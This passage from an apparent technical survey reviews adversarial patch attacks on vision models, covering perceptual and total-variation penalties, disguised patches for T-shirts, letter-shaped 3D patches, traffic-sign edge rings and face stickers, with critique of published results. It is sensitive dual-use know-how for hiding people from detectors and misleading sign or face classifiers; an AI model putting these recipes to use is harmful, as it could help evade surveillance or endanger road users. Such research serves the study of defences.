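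A penalty on this difference can include a budget, within which changes cost nothing. For a difference $d$ and a budget $B$, one such hinged distance is

$$h(d) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{d-B}{B}\right)$$

With a budget of 10 units, a pixel 8 units from the reference has a penalty of 0, and a pixel 15 units away has a penalty of 0.5. The penalty has no gradient within the budget, so this term doesn't restrict the attack's choice of colour there. A squared penalty pulls every altered pixel back towards the reference, even if the change is invisible.

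The penalty depends on whether the hinge is applied before or after averaging. Suppose half the pixels differ from the reference by 20 units and the rest match it. The average difference is 10, so a hinge applied to the average gives no penalty. A hinge applied to each pixel gives a penalty of 1 for every altered pixel, or 0.5 on average. Even the per-pixel version can under-penalize conspicuous spots, since a patch with 1% of its pixels 60 units away gets the same penalty as one with every pixel 10.5 units away.

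The budget also does not compare neighbouring pixels. If one pixel becomes 10 units lighter and the next 10 units darker, neither change is penalised, but together they can form a visible pattern. A printer may also be unable to produce a colour that is close to the reference. Shrestha and colleagues therefore treat appearance and reproducibility as complementary constraints.

### Distances between network features

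Content loss compares what a network computes from the two images. It uses the same table of filter outputs $F^l$ as style loss, but compares the entries directly instead of forming a Gram matrix:

$$L_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{N_l M_l}\sum_{i,k}\big(F^l_{ik}(p) - F^l_{ik}(r)\big)^2$$

Content loss compares each filter output with the reference's output at the same position, so it keeps features in place. In the two-filter example used earlier for style loss, the image with its features rearranged has a style loss of 0 but a content loss of 1. The image in which only the pairing of outputs changed has a style loss of 1/32 and a content loss of 1/4, so the two losses rank these images in opposite order.

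The choice of layer determines which changes content loss permits. Gatys and colleagues found that the early layers of VGG preserve an image almost exactly, while deeper layers keep the objects and their arrangement but lose exact pixel values. A content loss on a deep layer therefore allows changes in fine texture and colour.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), a feature distance fitted to human judgement. LPIPS takes outputs from several network layers and scales those at each position to a common length. It then squares the weighted differences between the two images, averages them over positions and adds up the layers. The weights come from experiments in which people chose which of two distorted images looked more like an original. An LPIPS of 0 means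 the method measures no difference.

An optimiser that lowers LPIPS directly may exploit errors in the network behind LPIPS, just as it exploits errors in the victim model. The patch could then score low but still look altered. LPIPS is therefore more informative as a check on a patch optimised with a different distance.

### The same picture, shifted and recoloured

An image of black and white vertical stripes, each 8 pixels wide, shows how much the measures disagree. In one altered version, the stripes are shifted sideways by 2 pixels. In the other, the white stripes are made ivory by lowering their blue value from 255 to 240.

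| Measure | Shifted by 2 pixels | White turned ivory |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any value (0 to 255) | 255 | 15 |
| Mean squared difference (values from 0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.75 | 0.9996 |
| Mean CIEDE2000 difference | 25 | 3.4 |
| Mean hinged distance, budget of 10 units | 2.25 | 0 |

Someone who saw the pictures one after the other might well miss the shift, but it scores far worse than the change of colour on every measure in the table, and its squared difference is more than 400 times as large. Hard-edged stripes are an extreme case, but sharp outlines in photographs have the same effect on a smaller scale.

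Feature distances are usually more tolerant of small shifts than pixel distances are. In the fifth block of VGG-19, neighbouring positions in the feature map are 16 pixels apart in the image, so a 2-pixel shift moves the picture by only an eighth of that distance. A content loss at that depth would normally change little, while one on an early layer would change more. Style loss would hardly change at any depth, except for effects at the picture's border.

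A pixel distance keeps the outlines of the reference in place, so the attack can mainly make small changes in colour and brightness. A deep content loss also lets an outline bend slightly or a detail move by a few pixels, but it would penalise moving an eye to the other side of a face.

### Starting from a natural image

Universal Physical Camouflage (UPC), which Huang, Gao and colleagues published in 2020, applies the per-pixel bound to a universal pattern. The pattern starts as a natural image, and after each step the program returns it to the permitted range around that image:

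$$p \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(p - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{attack}},\ r-\varepsilon,\ r+\varepsilon\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Huang and colleagues meant the pattern for physical use, and also used random views and a smoothness term.

The available results for UPC on YOLO detectors come from *DAP* (Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which presents a competing method. It reports mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A lower mAP means a stronger attack. UPC left YOLOv2 with an mAP of 48.62% and YOLOv4 with 64.21%, compared with 19.51% and 24.65% for DAP. The comparison probably understates UPC's strength, because Huang and colleagues designed UPC against a detector with a separate region-proposal stage, which YOLO models do not have. DAP's results come from patches optimised on the tested detector.

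*Legitimate Adversarial Patches* (Tan and colleagues, 2021) starts from a cartoon and optimises the patch in two stages to attack detectors in the physical world. A cartoon is a convenient reference because people expect flat, saturated colours on clothing or stickers, so strong colours stand out less than they would in a photograph. Without a bound or a penalty, however, the optimiser can still move the patch far from the starting image.

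### MVPatch and the cost of a closer match

MVPatch instead starts from random noise and pulls the patch towards a reference with a squared pixel distance:

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\|t(p) - t(r)\|^2$$

The transformation $t$ is a random rotation, flip or crop, and Zhou and colleagues apply the same one to both images. A flip moves both images' pixels together, so the distance stays the same, and a rotation changes it only through resampling and lost corners. Cropping gives pixels near the centre more weight. The term therefore works much like an ordinary squared distance and is just as sensitive to small shifts between the images.

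The attack loss averages the object confidence of five YOLO detectors. Zhou and colleagues also tried minimising only the highest of the five confidences. Across eight detectors, including three not used in the optimisation, averaging brought the mean mAP down to 32.20%, compared with 51.80% when minimising the highest confidence. The objective also includes smoothness and printability terms.

Zhou and colleagues then varied the weight on the reference distance and tested the resulting universal patches on the same eight detectors, with the unaltered reference picture as a control.

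| Patch | Euclidean distance from reference | Mean mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reference | 0 | 65.70% |
| Weight 3 | 1.99 | 39.69% |
| Weight 2.5 | 2.53 | 36.63% |
| Weight 2 | 3.12 | 33.98% |
| Weight 1 | 4.63 | 32.30% |
| Flat grey | 6.01 | 74.05% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 2 reduced the distance by a third and weakened the attack by only 1.7 points of mAP. Raising it from 2 to 3 reduced the distance by a similar proportion but weakened the attack by 5.7 points. The mAP did not rise steadily at the weights in between, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

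The unaltered reference lowered the mAP by 8.4 points more than the grey square did. Some pictures apparently interfere with a detector even without optimisation, so the reference is a better control than plain grey. The optimised patch lowered the mAP by 33.4 points more than the reference did at weight 1, and by 26.0 points more at weight 3. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 thus reduced the patch's net effect by about a fifth, while more than halving its distance from the reference. Zhou and colleagues chose a weight of 2.5, partly based on a naturalness score.

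For the physical test, volunteers held the patches against their chests at distances of 1 to 4 metres and angles of up to 90 degrees. The paper refers to printing, but it also mentions an iPad and uses the tablet's colours in the printability term, so the test probably used a screen. A screen emits light and has a different range of colours from print, so the results are weak evidence about patches on paper or cloth.

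Two MVPatch designs made YOLOv2 miss the person in 22.60% and 26.33% of photographs, compared with 5.03% for a harmless image, so their net success rates were about 18% and 21%. These are averages, and the attack depended heavily on the patch being close to the camera, with a success rate of 71.67% at 1 metre.

### DAP and patches on creased clothing

DAP is a universal patch for T-shirts. Its objective combines a detection loss with a similarity term and a smoothness term:

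$$L = L_{\text{det}} - 4\,c(p,r)^2 + 0.5\,L_{\text{tv}}$$

The detection loss multiplies each box's objectness by the probability that it contains a person, so the attack can succeed by lowering either. The similarity term is the squared cosine. The patch starts from random values.

Guesmi and colleagues squared the cosine to slow the similarity loss, which was falling faster than the detection loss, but this may have sped it up. The slope of $c^2$ is $2c$, which is steeper than that of $c$ whenever the cosine is above 0.5, and MVPatch's random noise scored 0.93. For images with values between 0 and 1, squaring would nearly double the gradient towards the reference.

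Removing the similarity term lowered the mAP of YOLOv3-tiny from 6.54% to 2.54% but turned the patch into conspicuous noise. The constraint weakened the attack on this detector by only 4 percentage points of mAP, perhaps partly because cosine similarity tolerates brightness changes.

The choice of reference image mattered more than the strength of the constraint. Guesmi and colleagues used a dog for the main patch and also tried a bicycle and a cat. On YOLOv3-tiny, mAP was 6.54% with the dog, 18.43% with the bicycle and 42.67% with the cat. On the larger YOLOv3 the order changed, with 32.63% for the dog, 38.87% for the cat and 45.46% for the bicycle. An attacker may therefore gain more by trying several pictures than by relaxing the constraint on one, but the best picture for one detector may not suit another.

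Patch size mattered even more. Guesmi and colleagues express it relative to the box around the person:

| Relative patch size | YOLOv3-tiny mAP |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.54% |
| 0.5 | 15.44% |
| 0.4 | 37.20% |
| 0.3 | 58.98% |

DAP's main result, an attack success rate of 93.46%, comes from the largest patch size. Guesmi and colleagues calculate this rate by subtracting the mAP from 100. Because mAP also depends on detection confidence and false detections, the rate is not the percentage of people the detector missed. They report no result for an unaltered dog picture of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from simply covering the person.

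A patch on clothing bends as the wearer moves. DAP simulates this during optimisation by choosing a random point and a crease direction, then shifting pixels along that direction. The size of the shift is multiplied by

$$m = 1 - \frac{\sin^2\theta\,\big[(x-x_0)^2+(y-y_0)^2\big]}{w^2+h^2}$$

where $(x_0,y_0)$ is the chosen point, $\theta$ is the angle between the crease and the line from that point to the pixel, and $w$ and $h$ are the patch's width and height. Pixels on the crease line move by the full amount. On a square patch, a pixel half a patch width away at right angles still moves by 87.5% of it. The formula therefore produces a broad, gentle distortion, not a sharp fold that hides part of the pattern.

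Simulated creases raised YOLOv3-tiny's mAP from 6.54% to 15.44% against DAP and from 10.02% to 69.20% against a competing GAN-made patch. Guesmi and colleagues attribute the larger rise to the GAN's limited range of images, but DAP had been optimised for these creases and the published GAN patch had not. When they optimised GAN patches with noise, rotation and creases, the mAP was between 21.53% and 29.82%. Optimising for creases therefore seems to explain most of the gap.

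Guesmi and colleagues also printed DAP on a T-shirt, at about 20 by 21 centimetres, and filmed one person wearing it roughly 3 metres from the camera. The wearer moved around, creased the shirt on purpose and sometimes covered the patch with a hand as a baseline. The paper reports a success rate of 65% against YOLOv3-tiny. The more detailed figures are hard to interpret because the true-positive and false-negative rates add up to 132% instead of the usual 100%. The video shows that the attack can work on moving cloth, but a test of one wearer at one distance is too limited to establish how often it would.

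### Hiding changes in existing texture

*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) uses the part of the photograph that the patch replaces as the reference. The method chooses a region, copies its pixels into the patch and alters them until a classifier gives the target label. It fits each patch to a single image, and the main tests are white-box.

People notice changes less in grass or gravel than on a smooth wall. IAP expresses this with a sensitivity value for each pixel, $S = 1/(\sigma + \lambda_0)$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the neighbouring pixels vary and $\lambda_0$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To avoid straight edges, the method uses the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation.

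The method then looks for the region with the highest total of $J/S$, where $J$ estimates how strongly each pixel supports the correct label. This favours places that are important to the classifier and already have a lot of texture. Once the region is fixed, the method penalises the weighted change

$$D = \frac{1}{wh}\sum_{k} S_k\,|x_k - \hat{x}_k|$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\hat{x}$ the altered one. A change of 0.1 costs about 10 where $\sigma$ is 0.01, but only 0.5 where $\sigma$ is 0.2. The same change is therefore twenty times cheaper in the textured area.

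IAP controls colour through the update itself. For each pixel, it averages the gradient $\bar{g}$ over the three colour channels and sets

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta\,\bar{g}\,\frac{\delta}{S}$$

All three channels of a pixel share the same gradient and sensitivity, so the update multiplies them by the same factor. A pixel with values of 200, 100 and 50 might become 180, 90 and 45, which is darker but has the same proportions of red, green and blue. A fully black pixel cannot change. The method sets no limit on brightness changes, and Dutta and Zhang acknowledge that individual pixels can become unnaturally light or dark.

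The tests of IAP used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with "toaster" as the target label and a patch that covered 14% of the image. The comparisons included the unconstrained patch of Brown and colleagues and projected gradient descent in a masked region, which could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels. The tests used LPIPS to measure the change within the patch.

| Victim model | Method | Attack success rate | LPIPS |
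|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Unconstrained patch | 99.1% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | Per-pixel bound | 97.8% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | IAP | 99.5% | 0.12 |
| Swin Transformer Base | Unconstrained patch | 97.9% | 0.77 |
| Swin Transformer Base | Per-pixel bound | 70.5% | 0.20 |
| Swin Transformer Base | IAP | 99.4% | 0.07 |

IAP succeeded more often than the per-pixel bound and had a lower perceptual distance, even though it allows larger changes to individual pixels. This suggests that the kind of change and its location matter more than its maximum size. Covering the object is unlikely to explain the result, because the attack had a set target label. The objective also did not include LPIPS, so the lower distance did not come from optimising that metric directly.

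When Dutta and Zhang replaced their update rule with Adam, a standard optimiser that changes the channels separately, success rose slightly but the patch became much more visible. They credit their own rule with most of the improvement in appearance. Raising the weight on $D$ also improved appearance at first, but slightly reduced success. Very high weights made the optimisation unstable and worsened both.

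Enlarging the IAP patch from 2% to 14% of the image raised the success rate from 72.2% to 99.4% and made the change within the patch less visible. The rust patches in the previous section became less similar to the original image as they grew, because a larger patch adds more rust. IAP can avoid this because a larger area lets it spread the necessary changes over more existing texture.

IAP's low visibility also helped it evade defences that look for patches. Dutta and Zhang tested six of these defences on ResNet-50, and IAP succeeded in 78.6% to 100% of cases. Against SAC, which segments and removes suspected patches, IAP succeeded every time, while none of the other four attacks exceeded 11.6%. Defences that rely on a patch standing out are therefore poorly suited to patches made from the image's own content.

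These results come from digital tests. For a small printed test, Dutta and Zhang started from a picture of a sticker instead of the background and accepted any wrong label. They photographed five kinds of object, with five images of each, and report an average success rate of 70%. This shows that the optimisation can produce a working printed sticker, but they did not test whether an invisible, targeted patch still works when printed.

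### Feature distances in recent patches

A perceptual term may also affect how well the optimisation works. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn a harmless seed picture into a patch, using VGG16 features to keep the patch similar to the seed. They did not print the patches. The trained network produces one pattern from a given seed, but the method positions it separately in each image.

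In an ablation of the loss terms, with placement guided by the classifier's sensitive areas, the attack loss alone gave a success rate of 73.84%. Adding the VGG16 term raised it to 74.92%, and adding a squared pixel distance as well raised it to 99.99%.

The ablation gives little support for any particular effect of the perceptual term, so it would be unsafe to conclude that resemblance strengthens an attack. Extra penalties cannot improve the best attack loss that the same network could reach, so any real gain must come from easier training. Patches trained with no attack loss still scored between 35.5% and 55.7%, and produced the chosen target label in 12% to 29% of cases. With 1,000 possible labels, that target rate is far above chance, so the seed may already have resembled the target. The results for the full objective at central and random positions also disagree with the paper's main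 results for what appears to be the same model.

*TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a content loss to disguise printed patches that misdirect robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Each patch is used for one task across different object layouts. Two disguised versions succeeded in 19 and 17 of 50 real-world trials, but the paper does not isolate the effect of the content loss.

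### Whether the reference fits the scene

A patch can match its reference closely and still look out of place. The distance terms in UPC, MVPatch, DAP and TRAP compare only the patch and the reference, so their values don't depend on where the patch appears. For example, Zhou and colleagues describe an intruder who holds up a patch disguised as a Van Gogh painting. Lowering the distance makes the patch a better copy of the painting, but carrying a painting past a security camera is still just as unusual.

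Choosing a suitable object to carry the patch can solve part of this problem. People expect pictures on T-shirts, so a dog on DAP's shirt is unlikely to look odd. A printed tablecloth, as in TRAP, may also be plausible in a kitchen, but less so in a laboratory. In both cases the picture's plausibility comes from the attacker's choice of object, which the optimisation does not influence.

IAP comes closest to avoiding the objection because its reference is already part of the scene. But like the blended patches of Xie and colleagues, it would no longer match once the view changed. A universal patch needs a picture that is acceptable in many places.

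An experiment could separate the two sources of suspicion by showing some people the unaltered reference image in the intended place and others the optimised patch in the same place. Any suspicion of the unaltered image would come from the choice of reference and its setting, and any additional suspicion of the patch would come from the optimisation. Zhou and colleagues used an unaltered image as a control for attack strength, and the same control would work for human judgement.

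## Logo shapes and recognisable designs

People expect to see logos on shirts and stickers on street furniture, so a patch that looks like one may not arouse suspicion. Researchers use the terms "adversarial logo" and "adversarial sticker" for three kinds of attack. In the first, the patch has the outline of a logo or letter but may contain any colours. In the second, the design inside the outline must also resemble a particular logo. The third uses an ordinary sticker with its design unchanged and searches only for a position that makes the model fail.

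### One formula for three kinds of attack

All three attacks combine an image $x$ with a patch $p$ by means of a mask $A$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = (1-A)\odot x + A\odot p$$

The mask is a grid the same size as the image, with 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two grids entry by entry, so the result shows the patch inside the mask and the original image outside it. The attacks differ in which part of the formula the attacker may change.

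| Attack | Mask | Interior |
|---|---|---|
| Logo-shaped patch | Fixed outline | Free |
| Recognisable logo | Fixed outline | Must resemble a known design |
| Unaltered sticker | Fixed outline, free position and angle | Fixed |

Some attacks free both parts. Guesmi and colleagues describe work on face recognition that optimises a patch's position and pattern together.

### What an outline guarantees

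During optimisation, the gradient for each patch pixel is the gradient for the image pixel it covers, multiplied by the mask. The mask is zero outside the outline, so patch pixels there receive no gradient and do not appear in the image. The outline is therefore a hard constraint, however long the optimisation runs.

The mask equals 1 inside the outline, so the gradient passes through unchanged and the optimiser can set colours as freely as in a square patch. A letter that fills 40% of a 256 by 256 pixel square still leaves about 79,000 of the square's 196,608 colour values free. An "H" full of multicoloured noise satisfies the mask, which is why Brown and colleagues needed a separate penalty to give their peace sign a tie-dye interior.

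### Letters on 3D models of people

*Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) studies letter-shaped patches on clothing. A flat patch changes shape when someone wears it and turns, so the researchers optimised the letters on 3D models of people instead of pasting them into photographs.

Each model is a mesh, a surface made of many small polygons. Wang and colleagues selected the polygons that would carry the letter and matched each one to a point on a flat texture. They did this once per body and kept the mapping fixed. All the bodies take their colours from the same texture, so updating it changes the letter on every body.

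A renderer then turns the mesh into a picture, which the program places on a background photograph and passes to the detector. An ordinary renderer assigns each pixel to a single polygon, and this abrupt assignment has no useful gradient. The differentiable renderer in this study approximates it with gradual transitions, so the gradient can pass from the detector's output through the picture and the mesh to the flat texture. The loss is the detector's highest confidence among the boxes that contain the person, plus a smoothness penalty, with no term for how closely the interior resembles a real logo.

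The success rate is the share of test images in which the detector misses the person. Wang and colleagues measured it for a letter trained and tested only on the front view, and for one trained and tested on 21 views within 10 degrees of the front.

| Letter and test | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| "H" from the front | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| "H" over 21 views | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| "G" from the front | 0.79 | 0.60 |
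| "G" over 21 views | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Without a letter, both detectors missed only 1% of the people. This rules out unrealistic rendering as the main cause of the failures, but not all of the remaining failures were necessarily due to the letter's pattern, since the letter also covered part of the body. The study did not test an "H" in a single colour, which would have measured the effect of covering the body. The detectors reported a person only at a confidence of at least 0.6 (YOLOv2) or 0.7 (YOLOv3). A person detected at 0.55 therefore counted as missed, and lower thresholds could only have reduced the attack's success rates.

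Wang and colleagues also made letters with Thys and colleagues' method, using flat rotations and shifts, and put them on the same bodies. These letters did worse across the 21 views and failed even from the front, because the curved clothing distorted them. The test favours the 3D method, whose letters were trained on this distortion, but it still shows that random flat transformations don't prepare a patch for a curved surface.

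### Wider angles, new bodies and other detectors

The 21 views span only 20 degrees. When Wang and colleagues tested YOLOv2 at angles from -50 to 50 degrees, attack success dropped sharply outside the trained range and approached zero. They suggest this happens because part of the letter disappears from view as the body turns. Training on more angles might help with moderate turns, but it can't restore the parts hidden from the camera.

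The letters also worked less well on a body not used in the optimisation. Letters trained on two of the three models had a mean success rate of 40% on the third. One unseen body is too small a sample to predict how well the letters would work on people of other builds or in looser clothes.

Letters trained on YOLOv2 had average success rates of 42% against the detector SSD and 46% against Faster R-CNN. These averages cover the full range of 100 degrees, so they are not comparable with the 0.88 in the table. If the rate for "H" on YOLOv2 fell in a straight line from 0.88 at 10 degrees to zero at 50, its average over the same range would be about 52%, and the letters would have worked almost as well on detectors they were not trained on. That is surprising, because patches usually lose much more of their effect in transfer. SSD and Faster R-CNN may have missed some of the rendered people even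 without a letter, since the 1% baseline covers only the two YOLO models.

### Does the shape of the letter matter?

Wang and colleagues compared the letters "G", "O", "C", "X", "T" and "H", training each from the front and testing it over the 21 views. Regular, symmetrical letters tended to do better, but "T" came last, behind even "C" and "G". They suggest that symmetry about a horizontal axis, which "T" lacks, may matter most.

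This is a conjecture, and the ranking is evidence against it, because "G" has no such symmetry either, yet it beat "T". Area is at least as plausible an explanation. On a grid of 5 by 5 squares, a block "T" fills 9 squares and an "H" fills 13, which gives the attack 44% more room and covers more of the person. Comparing letters of equal area, each with a plain version as a control, could distinguish the two explanations.

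All of these results come from simulation. Wang and colleagues printed nothing and left printability to future work, so the study gives little evidence of how a letter would perform on real cloth, with folds, changing light and a printer's limited colours.

### Patterns along the edge of a traffic sign

A mask can also keep a patch away from where people are likely to look. Ji, Hu and colleagues (*The Outline of Deception*, December 2025) reason that drivers look at the number or symbol in the middle of a traffic sign, so their method, TSEP-Attack, changes only a ring along the sign's edge.

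A segmentation model first finds the sign in the photograph. The program keeps the outermost contour, fills it in, and shrinks and expands the filled shape to obtain a ring on either side of the edge. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, or about 5 pixels in the 128-by-128-pixel images that Ji and colleagues used. On average, the ring covers less than 10% of the image. A neural network then generates a separate pattern for the ring in each photograph.

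Unlike the letters, the ring also has constraints on its interior. Penalties keep its average colour, saturation and texture close to those of the pixels it replaces. The colour penalty starts at a difference of 12 units, although differences above 10 are clearly noticeable on the scale that Ji and colleagues quote. The texture penalties switch off almost completely when the average colour difference reaches 14. Ji and colleagues intend this to settle the colours before the texture, but the optimiser may also be able to avoid the texture penalties by making the colour match slightly worse.

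The digital white-box tests used 265 images from 53 classes of sign. The highest success rates during 100 rounds of training were 84.1% for GTSRB-CNN, a traffic-sign network, and 92.0% for MobileNetV3, 80.1% for ResNet50 and 89.2% for ResNet18, which are general-purpose networks. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the model's best round. Wider rings succeeded more often, as did larger rust patches and larger DAP patches.

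Ji and colleagues present the ring as much less conspicuous than earlier attacks, but their similarity scores only partly support this. The ring had a mean SSIM of 0.929, well above the 0.783 for projected gradient descent, but Brown and colleagues' unconstrained patch scored higher, at 0.959. That patch measured 24 by 24 pixels, or 3.5% of the image, and small patches tend to get higher SSIM scores, as they did in the rust tests. Ji and colleagues plan a study with human observers but have not yet reported one.

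The physical test used whole signs printed on A4 paper and photographed with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. The classifiers recognised all the unaltered prints.

| Classifier | Success rate in print |
|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN (white-box) | 78.3% |
| ResNet50 (transfer) | 51.7% |
| ResNet18 (transfer) | 46.7% |
| MobileNetV3 (transfer) | 43.3% |

The transfer rates probably overstate what an attacker could expect, since Ji and colleagues printed the examples that had transferred best in the digital tests. Success also fell with distance, though the small prints make it hard to convert these distances to those for a full-sized sign. Ji and colleagues also printed the whole sign, so they did not have to attach the part of the ring that lies just outside its edge, where a real sign has no surface to stick it to.

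### Designs that have to stay recognisable

A patch that must look like a known logo needs a mask for its outline and some control over its interior, such as a penalty on its distance from a reference picture. This is hard because many logos consist of a few flat colours with sharp edges, and people know exactly how they should look. Flat areas also lack the busy texture that concealed IAP's changes.

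There is little evidence on how well patches with recognisable designs work. Duan and colleagues printed a Pikachu logo made with AdvCam but did not report its success rate. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a logo or cartoon character recognisable while changing its pose, viewpoint or background, and suggests printing the result on T-shirts. Its experiments used whole digital images of 26 objects and left out four others because of difficulties with text or cartoon-style content, which many logos contain.

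A QR code has to work as well as look familiar. According to *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022), adversarial QR patches start from a QR pattern inside a mask, and the optimiser then alters the pattern to fool the model. Starting from a QR pattern does not by itself keep the result close to a QR code.

A scanner could provide a clear test of whether an altered QR code still works. QR codes contain redundant data, so a phone can often read one with some damaged squares. An attacker could in principle alter a limited number of squares and keep a working code. A code may scan without looking right, or vice versa, so the test would complement a measure of visual similarity.

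Sharma and colleagues add that the harder attackers tried to hide such patches from people, the less effective the attacks became. They give no figures, and other results support this trade-off only when a given constraint is tightened, not for every change of method. MVPatch became less effective as it was made to match its reference picture more closely, but IAP beat a fixed per-pixel limit on both appearance and attack success. The survey also mentions PS-GAN, whose creators claim both natural appearance and strong attacks.

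### Stickers with an unaltered design

*Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) uses a real sticker, such as a child might put on their cheek, instead of generating a pattern that then has to be disguised. The method searches for a position and angle at which the sticker makes a face-recognition model misidentify the wearer. The attacker doesn't have to print anything, so the design can't lose colours or fine detail, and the search needs no smoothness or printability term.

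The attacker searches without gradients, by submitting images to the model and reading the identities and probabilities it returns. A second mask excludes the eyes, mouth and other features, partly so that the sticker does not interfere with checks that a live person is present. The program also bends the sticker digitally to follow the curve of the face.

Wei and colleagues tried one sticker at every permitted position on 1,000 images from each of two face datasets, LFW and CelebA, against the model FaceNet. The successful positions usually lay close together. Among the faces on which the sticker worked in at least one position, 96.5% in LFW and 97.8% in CelebA showed such clusters, and more than half had only one cluster. These percentages are not success rates, because they exclude faces on which no position worked.

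Effective positions cluster together, so the search takes less computation. Wei and colleagues use an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random positions and angles, combines and varies the better ones, and keeps the candidates that bring the model closest to an error. Their version looks for some new candidates near positions that already do well.

Clusters should also make the attack less sensitive to placement errors, since a sticker placed slightly off target may still land among positions that work. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) reports that people can rarely paste face stickers exactly where the design requires, and that such errors can severely weaken the attack. Its method, FaceAdv, generates a special pattern for each sticker and applies random shifts, rotations and changes of size to make the pattern more tolerant of these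 errors.

In a physical test with a moving face, Wei and colleagues fooled the model in 98.46% of video frames at best. The natural control is the same sticker at a random permitted position, where it would cover nearly the same area. Any gain over that control would come from the search alone.

The attack also needs the model's output probabilities, because the algorithm uses them to tell which of two unsuccessful positions came closer to causing an error. An entry system that only accepts or refuses a person would give the algorithm far less information.

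## Smoothness penalties

When an optimiser can set every pixel, it tends to fill the patch with fine, multicoloured noise. The most common remedy is total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. It needs no reference picture or outline, so researchers can combine it with almost any other constraint, as in AdvCam, UPC, MVPatch and DAP.

### Two forms of total variation

Let $p_{i,j}$ be the value of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The simplest form adds up the absolute differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right:

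$$\text{TV}_{\text{abs}} = \sum_{i,j} |p_{i+1,j}-p_{i,j}| + |p_{i,j+1}-p_{i,j}|$$

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, use this form. The other common form combines the two differences at each pixel before adding them up:

$$\text{TV}_{\text{sqrt}} = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{a_{i,j}^2 + b_{i,j}^2}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the difference between a pixel and its neighbour below, and $b_{i,j}$ is the difference between that pixel and its neighbour to the right.

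A square of 4 by 4 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, has 12 pairs of horizontal neighbours and 12 of vertical neighbours. On a checkerboard every pair differs, so the absolute form gives a score of 24. If the same eight black and eight white pixels are rearranged so that the left half is black and the right half white, only the four pairs across the boundary differ, and the score is 4.

| Pattern | Absolute form | Square-root form | Sum of squares |
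|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 24 | 18.7 | 24 |
| Half black, half white | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Even fade from black to white | 4 | 4 | 1.3 |

The last column gives the sum of squared differences without the square root, which Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) use in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*. Both forms of total variation give a sharp edge the same penalty as a gradual fade between the same two colours. The sum of squares gives the edge three times the penalty of the fade, so it pushes the patch towards soft blurs. Two papers that both report a "total variation loss" can therefore be using penalties that favour different kinds of pattern.

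### Why researchers penalise fine detail

Papers give two main reasons for the penalty. First, most photographs change gradually from pixel to pixel, so fine noise looks suspicious. Second, fine detail gets lost when someone prints the patch or views it from a distance, so an attack that depends on this detail fails.

Patch researchers usually credit the penalty to Sharif and colleagues, who attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames in 2016. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* cites that work for the first reason. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* cites it for the second, that printers and cameras handle fine noise poorly. *DOEPatch* (2023) offers some evidence that fine detail is lost this way. It reports that a patch's smoothness loss fell after the patch was printed on a cotton T-shirt and photographed. The paper attributes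 the fall to colours the printer could not reproduce, but blur would have the same effect.

Many papers merge the two reasons. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) introduces the penalty to address the limits of printers and cameras, then explains it by saying that it makes the patch look more realistic. The distinction matters when deciding whether to keep the penalty. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) shows its patches on a phone screen and removes the penalty from one version, arguing that smoothness matters less without printing. However, a distant camera also loses detail from a screen. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) also uses screens but keeps the penalty so that the camera can capture the patch reasonably well.

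*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) gives a third reason for a smoothness penalty, which applies even in a digital test. Its program shrinks a 250-by-150-pixel patch to fit each person in an image, and some patch pixels hardly affect the smaller version. These pixels receive almost no gradient, so they can keep their random starting colours. A small penalty pulls them towards their neighbours' colours.

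### How much detail reaches the camera

Total variation takes no account of viewing distance. In their study of roof decals, Shrestha and colleagues instead calculate how much detail the camera can record. They call one pixel of the patch's own design a texel, to distinguish it from a pixel of the camera image. The number of texels that fall within one image pixel, measured along one side, is

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

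where $R$ is the number of texels across the patch, $g$ is the distance on the ground that one image pixel covers, and $s$ is the patch's width. With 256 texels, 0.056 metres per pixel and a width of 2.0 metres, $\rho$ is 7.17. Each image pixel therefore covers about 51 texels and records roughly their average colour, so a checkerboard of single texels would appear as flat grey.

The decal is about 36 image pixels wide. A repeating pattern needs at least two image pixels for each cycle of light and dark, here about 14 texels, or 11 centimetres of roof. Shrestha and colleagues impose this band limit by blurring the patch before they paste it into the image. The blur is a hard constraint, so the optimiser gains nothing from detail that the camera would lose.

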